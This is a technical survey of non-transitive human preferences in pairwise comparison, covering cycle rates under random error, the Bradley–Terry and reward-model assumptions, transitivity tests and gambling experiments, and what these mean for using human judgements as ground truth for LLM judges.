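# Non-transitive human judgements in pairwise evaluation and their use as ground truth

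## Pairwise comparison, cycles and random error

Pairwise comparison measures quality by showing people two options at a time and asking which is better. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s for things that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes, and developers of language models have adopted it. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, often from different models, and picks the better one. Raters don't have to score each answer, but each choice covers only one pair, so any conclusion about the answers as a whole requires combining many choices.

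LLM judges, language models that compare or score the outputs of other models, now do much of this work. To test such a judge, researchers usually give it pairs that people have already compared and measure its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as the human rater. The human choices serve as the ground truth, meaning the labels that the researchers treat as correct. This works well if human preferences are transitive, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But a rater, or a panel of raters, may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all of them. A judge that ranks the three answers consistently can match at most two of the three choices, so its agreement rate on them cannot exceed 67%.

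### What rankings, win rates and reward models assume

Ranking A above B and B above C also means ranking A above C, even if no one has compared A with C. A ranking therefore clearly assumes transitivity. Two other common uses of pairwise data also assume it, but less obviously.

Instead of comparing every pair of models, an evaluator can run each model against one fixed baseline and rank them by win rate. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If B is the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A ranks first. By the same reasoning, B ranks first if C is the baseline, and C ranks first if A is. The top-ranked model changes with the baseline even though the raters' preferences stay the same. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that Xu and colleagues found this dependence on the baseline in the choices of LLM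 judges.

The other is the reward model, which assigns each answer a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons and then tune a language model to produce answers with high numbers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, leaving exact ties aside, a reward model can give the majority's choice the higher number in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each answer would need a higher number than the next, and the last would need a higher number than the first, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the preferences rank the answers from best to worst, and any numbers that decrease along that ranking will work. The result holds for any formula the reward model uses to turn numbers into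 probabilities.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In practice most reward models, and many leaderboards, rest on one particular formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it carries their names. Each option has a positive strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

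P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

Taking logarithms turns strengths into scores. With u = log a and v = log b, the same formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v))).

The chance that an option is chosen depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the option leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two.

The model cannot represent a cyclic preference, because in it A beats B more than half the time exactly when A's score is higher than B's. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each more than half the time, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

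The model does allow cycles in the observed results. Give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. A then beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 12% of the time. If a rater compares each pair once, the chance of seeing all three of those results is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The chance of the opposite cycle (A over C, C over B, B over A) is also 6.4%. Hamilton and colleagues list this equality as the "product rule", which holds for every triple in the model. About 13% of triples therefore come out cyclic although the underlying scores are in perfect order, and the cycles run equally often in both directions. The mere presence of cycles is not evidence against the model, but a strong surplus in one direction would be.

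Fitting the model to preferences that really are cyclic does not reveal the cycle. If each pair is compared the same number of times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two thirds of those comparisons, all three options win equally often and the model gives them equal scores. Anyone reading those scores would think the raters were indifferent, even though there is a clear majority on every pair.

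Transitivity is not enough for the model's formula to hold exactly, because the log odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) must also sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a case in which A beats B and A beats C, each about 60% of the time, while B beats C about 88% of the time. The majorities are transitive, with A on top, but the fitted scores put B above A because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Preference models that score a pair of answers jointly can represent cycles, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, but they don't give each answer a single score to rank by.

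### Cycles in a group

Cyclic data can arise even when no rater has a cyclic preference, for example from three raters who each rank the answers in a consistent order. The Marquis de Condorcet described this for voters in the eighteenth century, and the same applies to raters comparing a language model's answers.

| Rater | Order, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
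| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and nobody has made a mistake.

How often majority cycles occur depends on how much the raters differ. If three raters each draw one of the six possible orders of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues considered every possible mixture of the six orders in a large population and found by simulation that about 6% produce a majority cycle. They also proved that with at least three raters, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The theorem assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which no answer is overwhelmingly stronger than the rest. It therefore applies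 better to a large pool of competent answers that differ mainly in style than to a pool where some answers are plainly right and others plainly wrong, since raters will mostly agree on those.

When a dataset pools votes from many people who each compared only one or two pairs, it doesn't show whose preferences a cycle reflects, because each comparison in the cycle may come from different people.

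### Cycles from random error

A single rater with a transitive order will also produce cycles by making mistakes. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the rater picks the better answer in each of the three comparisons with probability p. Three comparisons with two outcomes each give eight possible results, of which six are transitive and two are cycles (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995, *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*).

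- A over B, B over C, C over A. The rater is right twice and wrong once, which has probability p²(1 − p).
- B over A, C over B, A over C. The rater is wrong twice and right once, which has probability p(1 − p)².

Adding them gives

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)[p + (1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

A rater who flips a coin judges each pair correctly with probability p = 0.5 and produces a cycle in 25% of triples. The rate falls to 16% at p = 0.8 and is still 9% at p = 0.9.

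The derivation assumes that the rater is equally accurate on all three pairs and that the errors are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A and C should usually be the easiest pair to tell apart because they are at opposite ends of the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who gets A against B and B against C right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) gets A against C right at odds of 16 to 1, which lowers the cycle rate from 16% to 7.5%. More generally, if the rater is at least as accurate on A against C as on the easier of the other two pairs, the cycle rate cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is now the accuracy on that easier pair. In ordinary cases, the simple formula is therefore closer to an upper bound than to an estimate.

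Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. If raters easily see that A is better than B and that B is better than C, but seldom notice why A is better than C, the rate of cycles can rise towards one half.

If a rater's judgements are not independent, cycles can be more or less common than the formula predicts. A rater who remembers earlier choices and tries to be consistent will produce fewer. A rater who always picks the answer shown first, an extreme form of position bias, will produce a cycle every time if the pairs are shown as A–B, B–C and C–A.

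### Cyclic preferences in one person

One person may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without making any mistakes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, says such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Condorcet's example of three raters can be adapted to a single rater who cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity. Suppose the answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity. If the rater picks whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time the rater applies the rule. The rule is reasonable, but it does not produce an order. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices between gambles in 1969.

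Repeating the comparisons is the obvious way to test whether a cycle comes from random error. Maas and colleagues recommend showing each pair to the same person an odd number of times, commonly three or five, and separating out the choices that never change. Their method removes cycles that depend on inconsistent choices, but if the stable choices themselves form a cycle, it keeps that cycle as possibly genuine. The error model supports this approach. For a rater with p = 0.8, a single round of comparisons yields a cycle 16% of the time, while three independent rounds all yield the same cycle only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent both within and between rounds. If a bias affects every round in the same way, repetition can't distinguish it from a preference.

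### Counting cycles

With more than three options, the usual measure is the number of cyclic triples. Nothing is lost by ignoring longer circles, since Liu and colleagues show that, where there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Nor does anyone need to inspect the triples one by one. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who introduced the count in 1940, summarised a full set of comparisons by the number of wins of each option, and those numbers are enough. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, give the formula. If n options have won s₁, s₂, …, sₙ comparisons, then

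cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − [s₁(s₁ − 1)/2 + … + sₙ(sₙ − 1)/2].

The first term is the total number of triples, and the bracket is the number of transitive ones. In a transitive triple, exactly one option beats both others, while in a cycle each option beats only one. An option with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so summing this over all options counts each transitive triple once.

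Take five answers and one rater who compares every pair. There are ten comparisons, hence ten wins to share out, and also ten triples.

| Wins of the five answers | Transitive triples | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 |

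Five answers allow at most five cyclic triples. The last row arises when the answers sit in a ring and each beats the next two, so that A beats B and C, B beats C and D, and so on. Even then, half of the triples, such as A, B, C, are transitive. Kendall and Babington Smith give the maximum for n options as (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. As n grows, this approaches a quarter of all triples, which is also the share that coin-flipping produces on average. With twenty options, the maximum is 330 cyclic triples out of 1,140, and coin-flipping produces 285 on average. A cycle share of 25% is therefore half the maximum for five options but about 86% of the maximum for twenty.

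When there are few answers to compare, random choices can also produce a ranking with no cycles. Ten comparisons among five answers have 1,024 possible outcomes, and 120 of them contain no cycle. A rater who chooses at random will therefore produce a consistent ranking of five answers 12% of the time. With three answers, this happens 75% of the time.

### Weak stochastic transitivity

Even careful raters make mistakes, so a usable definition of transitivity has to concern probabilities rather than single choices. The standard minimal definition is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that, for any three options, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes it as one of the least restrictive conditions of its kind. The Bradley–Terry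 model implies this condition, but preferences can satisfy it without fitting the model, as in Xing's 60–60–88 example. A rater who is right 80% of the time on every pair satisfies the condition and still produces cycles.

Condorcet's panel violates it. A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and A beats C only one third of the time. So would a single person who held those same three orders at different moments, each a third of the time. That person never has a cyclic preference, only a changeable one. Regenwetter and colleagues have a model for this case, in which someone draws a transitive order afresh for each choice, and *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* sets out the test that goes with it. For every three options the choice probabilities must satisfy

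P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The changeable person passes this test, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Conversely, probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail the test, since they give 1.2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states that neither condition implies the other. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity is thus good evidence against a single fixed order with random slips, but it is not by itself evidence that any person's preferences are cyclic.

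Evidence for transitivity is hard to obtain. Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, and Toyoda points out that failing to reject it shows only that the evidence of a violation was insufficient. Toyoda's own test takes a violation as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it supports transitivity. By the test's formula, three options whose pairs each split 60 to 40 in a transitive pattern need about 105 comparisons per pair before a researcher can affirm transitivity at the 5% level, and few raters of chatbot answers have made that many.

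### What a count has to beat

A count of cycles can be interpreted only by comparing it with the number expected from random error, which depends on how often the rater errs. Five answers form ten triples. On average, 1.6 of these will be cyclic if the rater is right 80% of the time on every pair, and 2.5 if the rater picks at random. An observed count of two falls between these averages.

Repeated comparisons give an estimate of how often random error should produce cycles, even when nobody knows which answer is better. A rater with accuracy p who sees the same pair twice reverses the first choice with probability 2p(1 − p), because a reversal requires one right choice and one wrong one. This is twice the expected cycle rate if errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. A rater who changes 32% of choices on a second showing should then produce cycles in 16% of triples. If a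 study reports cycles but not the raters' reliability (how consistently they reproduce each other's labels or their own), readers cannot tell whether random error alone would explain the cycles.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) raised an objection of this sort in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a neuroscience study. The study had sorted its participants by its own index of intransitivity, which was not based on a model of choice. The commentary reclassified them using weak stochastic transitivity and the model of changing orders. Later studies include the comparison in their design. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had language models choose between films and compared the share of cyclic triples with two simulated benchmarks. The first replaces every choice with a coin flip, which tests whether the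 choices have any order at all. The second draws choices from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which tests whether there are more cycles than an order plus noise would produce. The second benchmark is much harder to beat, and it is the one that bears on whether preferences are cyclic.

Xing applied a benchmark of the second kind to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Even the best-fitting set of scores could not explain 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which contains no cyclic preferences, gave 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but sampling noise alone would account for more than half of the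 4.2%. The rest may come from pooling votes across many people and prompts, which Xing warns can create cyclic patterns on its own.

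## Gambling experiments: whether one person's choices run in a circle

Pooled votes cannot show whether any one voter has cyclic preferences. To find out, a researcher has to put the same choices to the same person many times. Psychologists have mostly done this with gambles, because they can precisely set a gamble's two attributes, the prize and the chance of winning it. They can also play one of the chosen gambles for real money at the end, which gives people a reason to choose carefully.

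### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles in which a better chance of winning always came with a smaller prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 | $1.83 |

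Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. It is easy to see that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but 7/24 and 8/24 of a disc look almost the same. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. Such a person would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but would prefer e to a.

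Tversky did not expect everyone to choose this way, so he first screened for people who did. In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Eight preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred e to a. Only those eight took part in the main experiment. They came once a week for five weeks and compared every pair four times per session, so each person judged each pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

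Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and every violation ran in the predicted direction. Participant 1 chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column this often:

| | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This participant usually took the larger prize when two gambles were one or two steps apart, and the better chance of winning when they were three or four steps apart. These choices formed cycles, such as a over c (70%), c over e (60%) and e over a (85%).

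Because the eight students were preselected, the result of six out of eight cannot be used to estimate how common intransitive choosers are. If the ten students who failed to qualify would all have chosen transitively, the rate would be six in 18. Tversky's stated aim was to learn whether and under what conditions an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, rather than whether people are transitive in general.

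The participants did not notice that their choices were intransitive. One of them explained that he chose the higher prize when two gambles were similar and the higher probability when they were very different. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

### The lexicographic semiorder

The rule this participant described is called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it chooses between two options on the main attribute if they differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise on the second attribute. The rule is "lexicographic" because the main attribute takes priority, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary, and a "semiorder" because small differences are ignored.

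Suppose the main attribute is the chance of winning and the person ignores differences of up to 2/24.

- **a or c?** The chances differ by 2/24, which is too little to count. The prize decides, and $5.00 beats $4.50, so the person chooses a.
- **c or e?** The chances again differ by 2/24. The prize decides, and $4.50 beats $4.00, so the person chooses c.
- **a or e?** The chances differ by 4/24. That exceeds the threshold, so the person chooses e.

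The person applied the same rule correctly in all three choices. The choices form a cycle because two differences that are each too small to count add up to one large enough to count.

Over all ten pairs, this threshold gives each gamble two wins and so produces five cyclic triples, the most that five options allow. Participant 1's majority choices match this pattern on every pair. A threshold of 1/24 or 3/24 would produce three cyclic triples. The choices would be transitive with no threshold, because the chance of winning would decide every pair, and with a threshold of 4/24 or more, because the prize would. The rule therefore produces cycles only if some differences in the chance of winning fall below the threshold and others above it.

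A second experiment used options with three attributes, so it is closer to judging written answers. Tversky asked 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants, each described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is a sensible reason to ignore small differences. He kept the 15 students whose first choices fitted the rule, estimated a threshold for each of them to make the test as sensitive as possible, and gave them five new applicants spaced around it. Of the triples formed by their majority choices, 30.7% were cyclic. The best-fitting transitive preferences predicted 19.9%, the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%, and coin-flipping would have produced 25%.

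Tversky also worked out how general the problem is. Suppose that a person compares two options one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. The person then prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Here uᵢ is the value of an option on attribute i, and φᵢ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only if every φ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. The person would then make the same choices by scoring each option separately and comparing the totals. With two attributes, the two functions must be identical apart from a change of scale. The lexicographic semiorder violates this requirement because its function for the main attribute stays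 at zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

### Switching between transitive orders

Tversky's statistics have held up less well than the theory. Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants at the 5% level, but Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that the test had used the wrong reference distribution. The usual distribution does not apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of what a hypothesis permits. With the right one, only one of the violations was significant. A Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it did not allow for people switching between transitive orders.

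In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made that possibility their main objection. They argued that even a clear violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. Their example is an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the place closest to where she is teaching. Her order of preference is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. These are the orders of Condorcet's three raters. If the student offers her each pair of places equally often on each day, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her order on any given day is transitive.

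Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the condition, given earlier, that every mixture of transitive orders must satisfy. It is known as the triangle inequality:

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1,

where P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y. The condition follows from transitivity in a few steps. Take any single order and count 1 for each statement that is true of it. If the order places x above y and y above z, it must also place x above z, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two statements is true, the left side cannot exceed 1 either. Since no order gives more than 1, no mixture of orders can average more than 1. Someone who always prefers x to y, y to z and z to x scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. With up to five options the test is also complete, in the sense that some mixture of transitive orders can produce any choice rates that satisfy all the inequalities.

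Tversky's participant 1 broke six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles. For a, d and e, the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, so the standard error of the sum is about 0.16, and the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.34 for all of this participant's choices together. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly.

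They applied the same test to 107 data sets from other studies, each pooled across participants, and found four significant violations, about as many as expected by chance. They then ran their own experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected. Each student judged every pair 20 times within each of three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, one had gambles with equal average winnings, and one offered goods such as film rentals or paperback books as prizes. Two of the resulting 54 data sets significantly violated the triangle inequalities, fewer than the 2.7 expected by chance at a 5% error rate.

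But both violations came from the same student. If they were false alarms spread randomly over the 54 data sets, there would be about a 4% chance of both coming from one person. The results fit the view that only one student was intransitive at least as well as the view that everyone was transitive.

The experiment also shows why a raw count of cycles is weak evidence of intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues divided each student's choices into 20 complete rounds and counted the cyclic triples, with a maximum of 100 for each set of five gambles. The student who failed the test had 29 cyclic triples with the updated Tversky gambles, while another had 49 with the equal-value gambles and satisfied every inequality. The 20 rounds contain 200 triples in all, and coin-flipping would make about 50 of them cyclic. Someone who flips a coin on every pair scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and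 passes easily, so passing does not show that a person has any stable order.

### Separating errors from changes of mind

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) argues that people with transitive preferences can fail the triangle inequality and people with cyclic preferences can pass it. A person who always prefers X to Y to Z might choose the wrong option by mistake in 10% of comparisons between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. The choice rates are then 90%, 90% and 70%. This person fails the test because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, even though their preferences are never cyclic.

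Conversely, someone might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, hold the reverse cycle another third, and rank them X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out in the averages, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z two thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, although the person's preferences are cyclic most of the time.

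Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses the complete pattern of three choices instead of the separate choice rates for each pair. Participants see every pair twice within a short session. The model assumes that their preferences stay the same during a session but may change between sessions, so a reversed choice within a session means an error on one of the two showings. The model estimates a separate error rate for each pair from the share of reversals. A person whose true preferences form a cycle should often make the same three cyclic choices both times, a pattern that random errors will seldom produce.

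Three comparisons have eight possible patterns, six transitive and two cyclic. The model estimates how often each one is the person's true preference. To test transitivity, Birnbaum sets the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns to zero and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse. The method depends on the assumption that preferences are stable within a session. However, it allows for both errors and changes of mind, whereas the triangle inequality allows only for changes of mind.

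### Counting wins

Tversky found cycles by starting from a rule that predicts them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, did the same with a different rule, choosing whichever option is more likely to give the better result. They took it from a paradox that the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959. A simple illustration uses three sets of numbers, A = {2, 4, 9}, B = {1, 6, 8} and C = {3, 5, 7}. If you draw one number at random from each of two sets, there are nine equally likely pairings, and the higher number wins.

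- **A against B:** 2 beats 1, 4 beats 1, and 9 beats 1, 6 and 8. A wins five of nine.
- **B against C:** 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats 3, 5 and 7. B wins five of nine.
- **C against A:** 3 beats 2, 5 beats 2 and 4, and 7 beats 2 and 4. C wins five of nine.

Each set is more likely than not to beat the next, and the last to beat the first. All three average 5. The cycle appears because the rule counts how often a set wins and ignores the margin.

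The rater described earlier, who picked whichever answer was better on two of accuracy, clarity and brevity, was counting wins in the same way. The nine numbers reproduce that example when they serve as quality scores, with higher scores being better:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Every answer has the same total score, but the cycle produced by counting wins does not depend on this. If A's accuracy rose from 9 to 12, A would have the highest total by three points but would still lose to C on two of the three qualities. In Tversky's terms, counting wins is a limiting case of a non-linear φ, in which every advantage counts the same whatever its size.

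### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna built ten triples of lotteries loosely modelled on the paradox, plus an eleventh as a control. Each lottery had three equally likely prizes. In the triple that produced the most cycles, the prizes were:

| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

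X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Someone who picks the gamble more likely to win should therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick compared every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and received the winnings from one randomly drawn question. Across the ten designed triples, 26.5% of their response patterns were cyclic, compared with 6% in the control. In the triple above, about 60% were cyclic, and one cyclic pattern was more common than all six transitive patterns together. But most people who cycled chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the reverse of the cycle that counting wins predicts. Over all ten triples, cycles in this reverse direction outnumbered the others by 19 to 7.

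Random error is unlikely to explain all of these cycles. The 51 most consistent participants, who changed ten or fewer choices between the two rounds, averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20. The other 49 averaged 4.6. If errors had caused the cycles, the less consistent group should have had more. Participants repeated all three of their choices in a triple 366 times, and 117 of those repeated patterns (32%) were cyclic.

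Switching between transitive orders does not explain the results either, at least if people draw a new order for each choice. By the triangle inequality, the three choice rates around a circle then add up to at most 2. Their product, the chance of seeing that cycle, is therefore at most (2/3)³, or 29.6%. In the triple above, 59% of participants gave the reverse cycle in the first round.

Butler and Pogrebna also had participants rank all three lotteries at once. Participants put Y first in 48.5% of these rankings, although they had chosen it over Z in only 35.5% of direct comparisons. Anyone who ranks Y first must place it above Z, so if the same fixed mixture of transitive orders had produced both sets of answers, Y could not have come first more than 35.5% of the time. Adding X to the choice evidently changed how people compared Y with Z. A ranking of three options may therefore disagree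 with pairwise choices even when the same people provide both.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) tested whether the cycles remained after allowing each pair its own error rate. Violations of transitivity were statistically significant in eight of the 11 triples, but Birnbaum considered the evidence convincing in only three. In those three, the reverse cycle was the true preference of an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of participants. The evidence for counting wins was much weaker, since no more than seven people in 100 repeated the cycle it predicts in any triple. The reverse cycle is more consistent with regret theory, in which large differences between prizes have a disproportionate influence on choices.

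The 51% estimate, for the triple shown above, is the least reliable of the three because the model fitted that triple poorly and the other two well. Of the 59 people who gave the reverse cycle in the first round, 33 did not repeat it in the second, while only 13 moved to it from another pattern. The ranking task came between the two rounds and may have led some people to revise their preferences. Butler (2020) accepted in a reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, that the evidence for the reverse cycles was the more convincing, and noted that the original paper had not predicted a direction.

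These were group results, so they could come from many people who cycle occasionally or a few who cycle all the time. In April 2020 Birnbaum ran an experiment to find out. Using four of the triples, it put every comparison to each student 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. It also made counting wins easier by letting the same coloured marble decide both lotteries:

| Marble | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
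| Red | $15 | $10 | $27 |
| White | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Blue | $3 | $10 | $5 |

X now beats Y on two colours, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The colours play the same part as accuracy, clarity and brevity in the earlier example.

After excluding two students who answered almost at random, Birnbaum found significant evidence that seven of the remaining 22 had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive. Cyclic patterns made up about 14% of the estimated true preferences, with 9% in the direction of counting wins and 5% in the reverse. Only one student counted wins consistently in all four triples. The reverse cycle that had accounted for an estimated 51% of Warwick students in the triple above now accounted for 2%. Birnbaum's students came from a different population, made many more choices and saw lotteries whose outcomes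 were linked, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

Choice rates averaged over many sessions can obscure a cycle. One student gave varied answers at first, then settled on counting wins and repeated the resulting cycle without exception in the last eight sessions. Yet the student's choice rates over all 30 sessions satisfy the triangle inequality in all four triples.

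### How common individual cycles are

With gambles like Tversky's, lasting cycles seem to be rare. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, tested 1,405 people and found that very few cycled systematically. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, compared different ways in which variable choices can be transitive and concluded that almost all their participants were transitive. They disagree with Birnbaum that the true-and-error model is uniquely suited to testing transitivity, but they reach much the same conclusion about these gambles.

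*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, a 2020 reanalysis by Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis of seven studies with 129 participants, reports a higher figure. About 30% of participants appeared to violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way expected if people compare options one attribute at a time. Birnbaum objects that some of them may only have been switching between transitive orders, as the academic did. The 30% is therefore better read as the share of participants whose choice rates run in a circle than as the share with cyclic preferences.

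The lexicographic semiorder also may not explain the few lasting cycles. In one test, people choose between a 95% chance of $95 (otherwise $5) and a 95% chance of $55 (otherwise $20), and also between the same prizes with both chances reduced to 10%. A person who compares attributes one at a time should choose the same way both times, because the chances are equal within each choice. Birnbaum reports that even the people who cycled systematically often did not. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found few people whose choices fitted any version of the rule. Tversky showed that the rule can produce cycles, but it may not be their usual cause.

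How often people's choices form a cycle depends heavily on the options they are given. Tversky gave 36 other students the qualifying test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion for a cycle with the original set, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. Butler and Pogrebna changed the triple shown above so that the lowest prize in Z was smaller than the lowest prize in X, and raised Z's top prize to compensate. Cyclic patterns fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. Missing or unfamiliar information may also contribute to cycles. Müller-Trede and colleagues used both to induce them, and a later true-and-error analysis found significant evidence of the predicted cycle in five of 22 participants.

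The best current estimates are therefore that very few people choose in cycles with ordinary gambles and about a third do with lotteries designed to produce cycles, most of them only some of the time. Cycles are most likely when no option is clearly better, each has an advantage on a different attribute, and people weigh small and large differences out of proportion. Competent answers to the same prompt can easily meet the first two conditions. Gambling experiments cannot show whether raters meet the third, and few evaluation datasets contain the repeated judgements by one person needed to find out.

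## Translation rankings: cycles in a human benchmark

Some evaluation datasets contain thousands of comparisons by many people. One of the oldest comes from the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), now a conference, which has run an annual contest between translation systems since 2006. In each task, such as French to English, raters compare the entries, and for years WMT turned their judgements into a ranking from best to worst.

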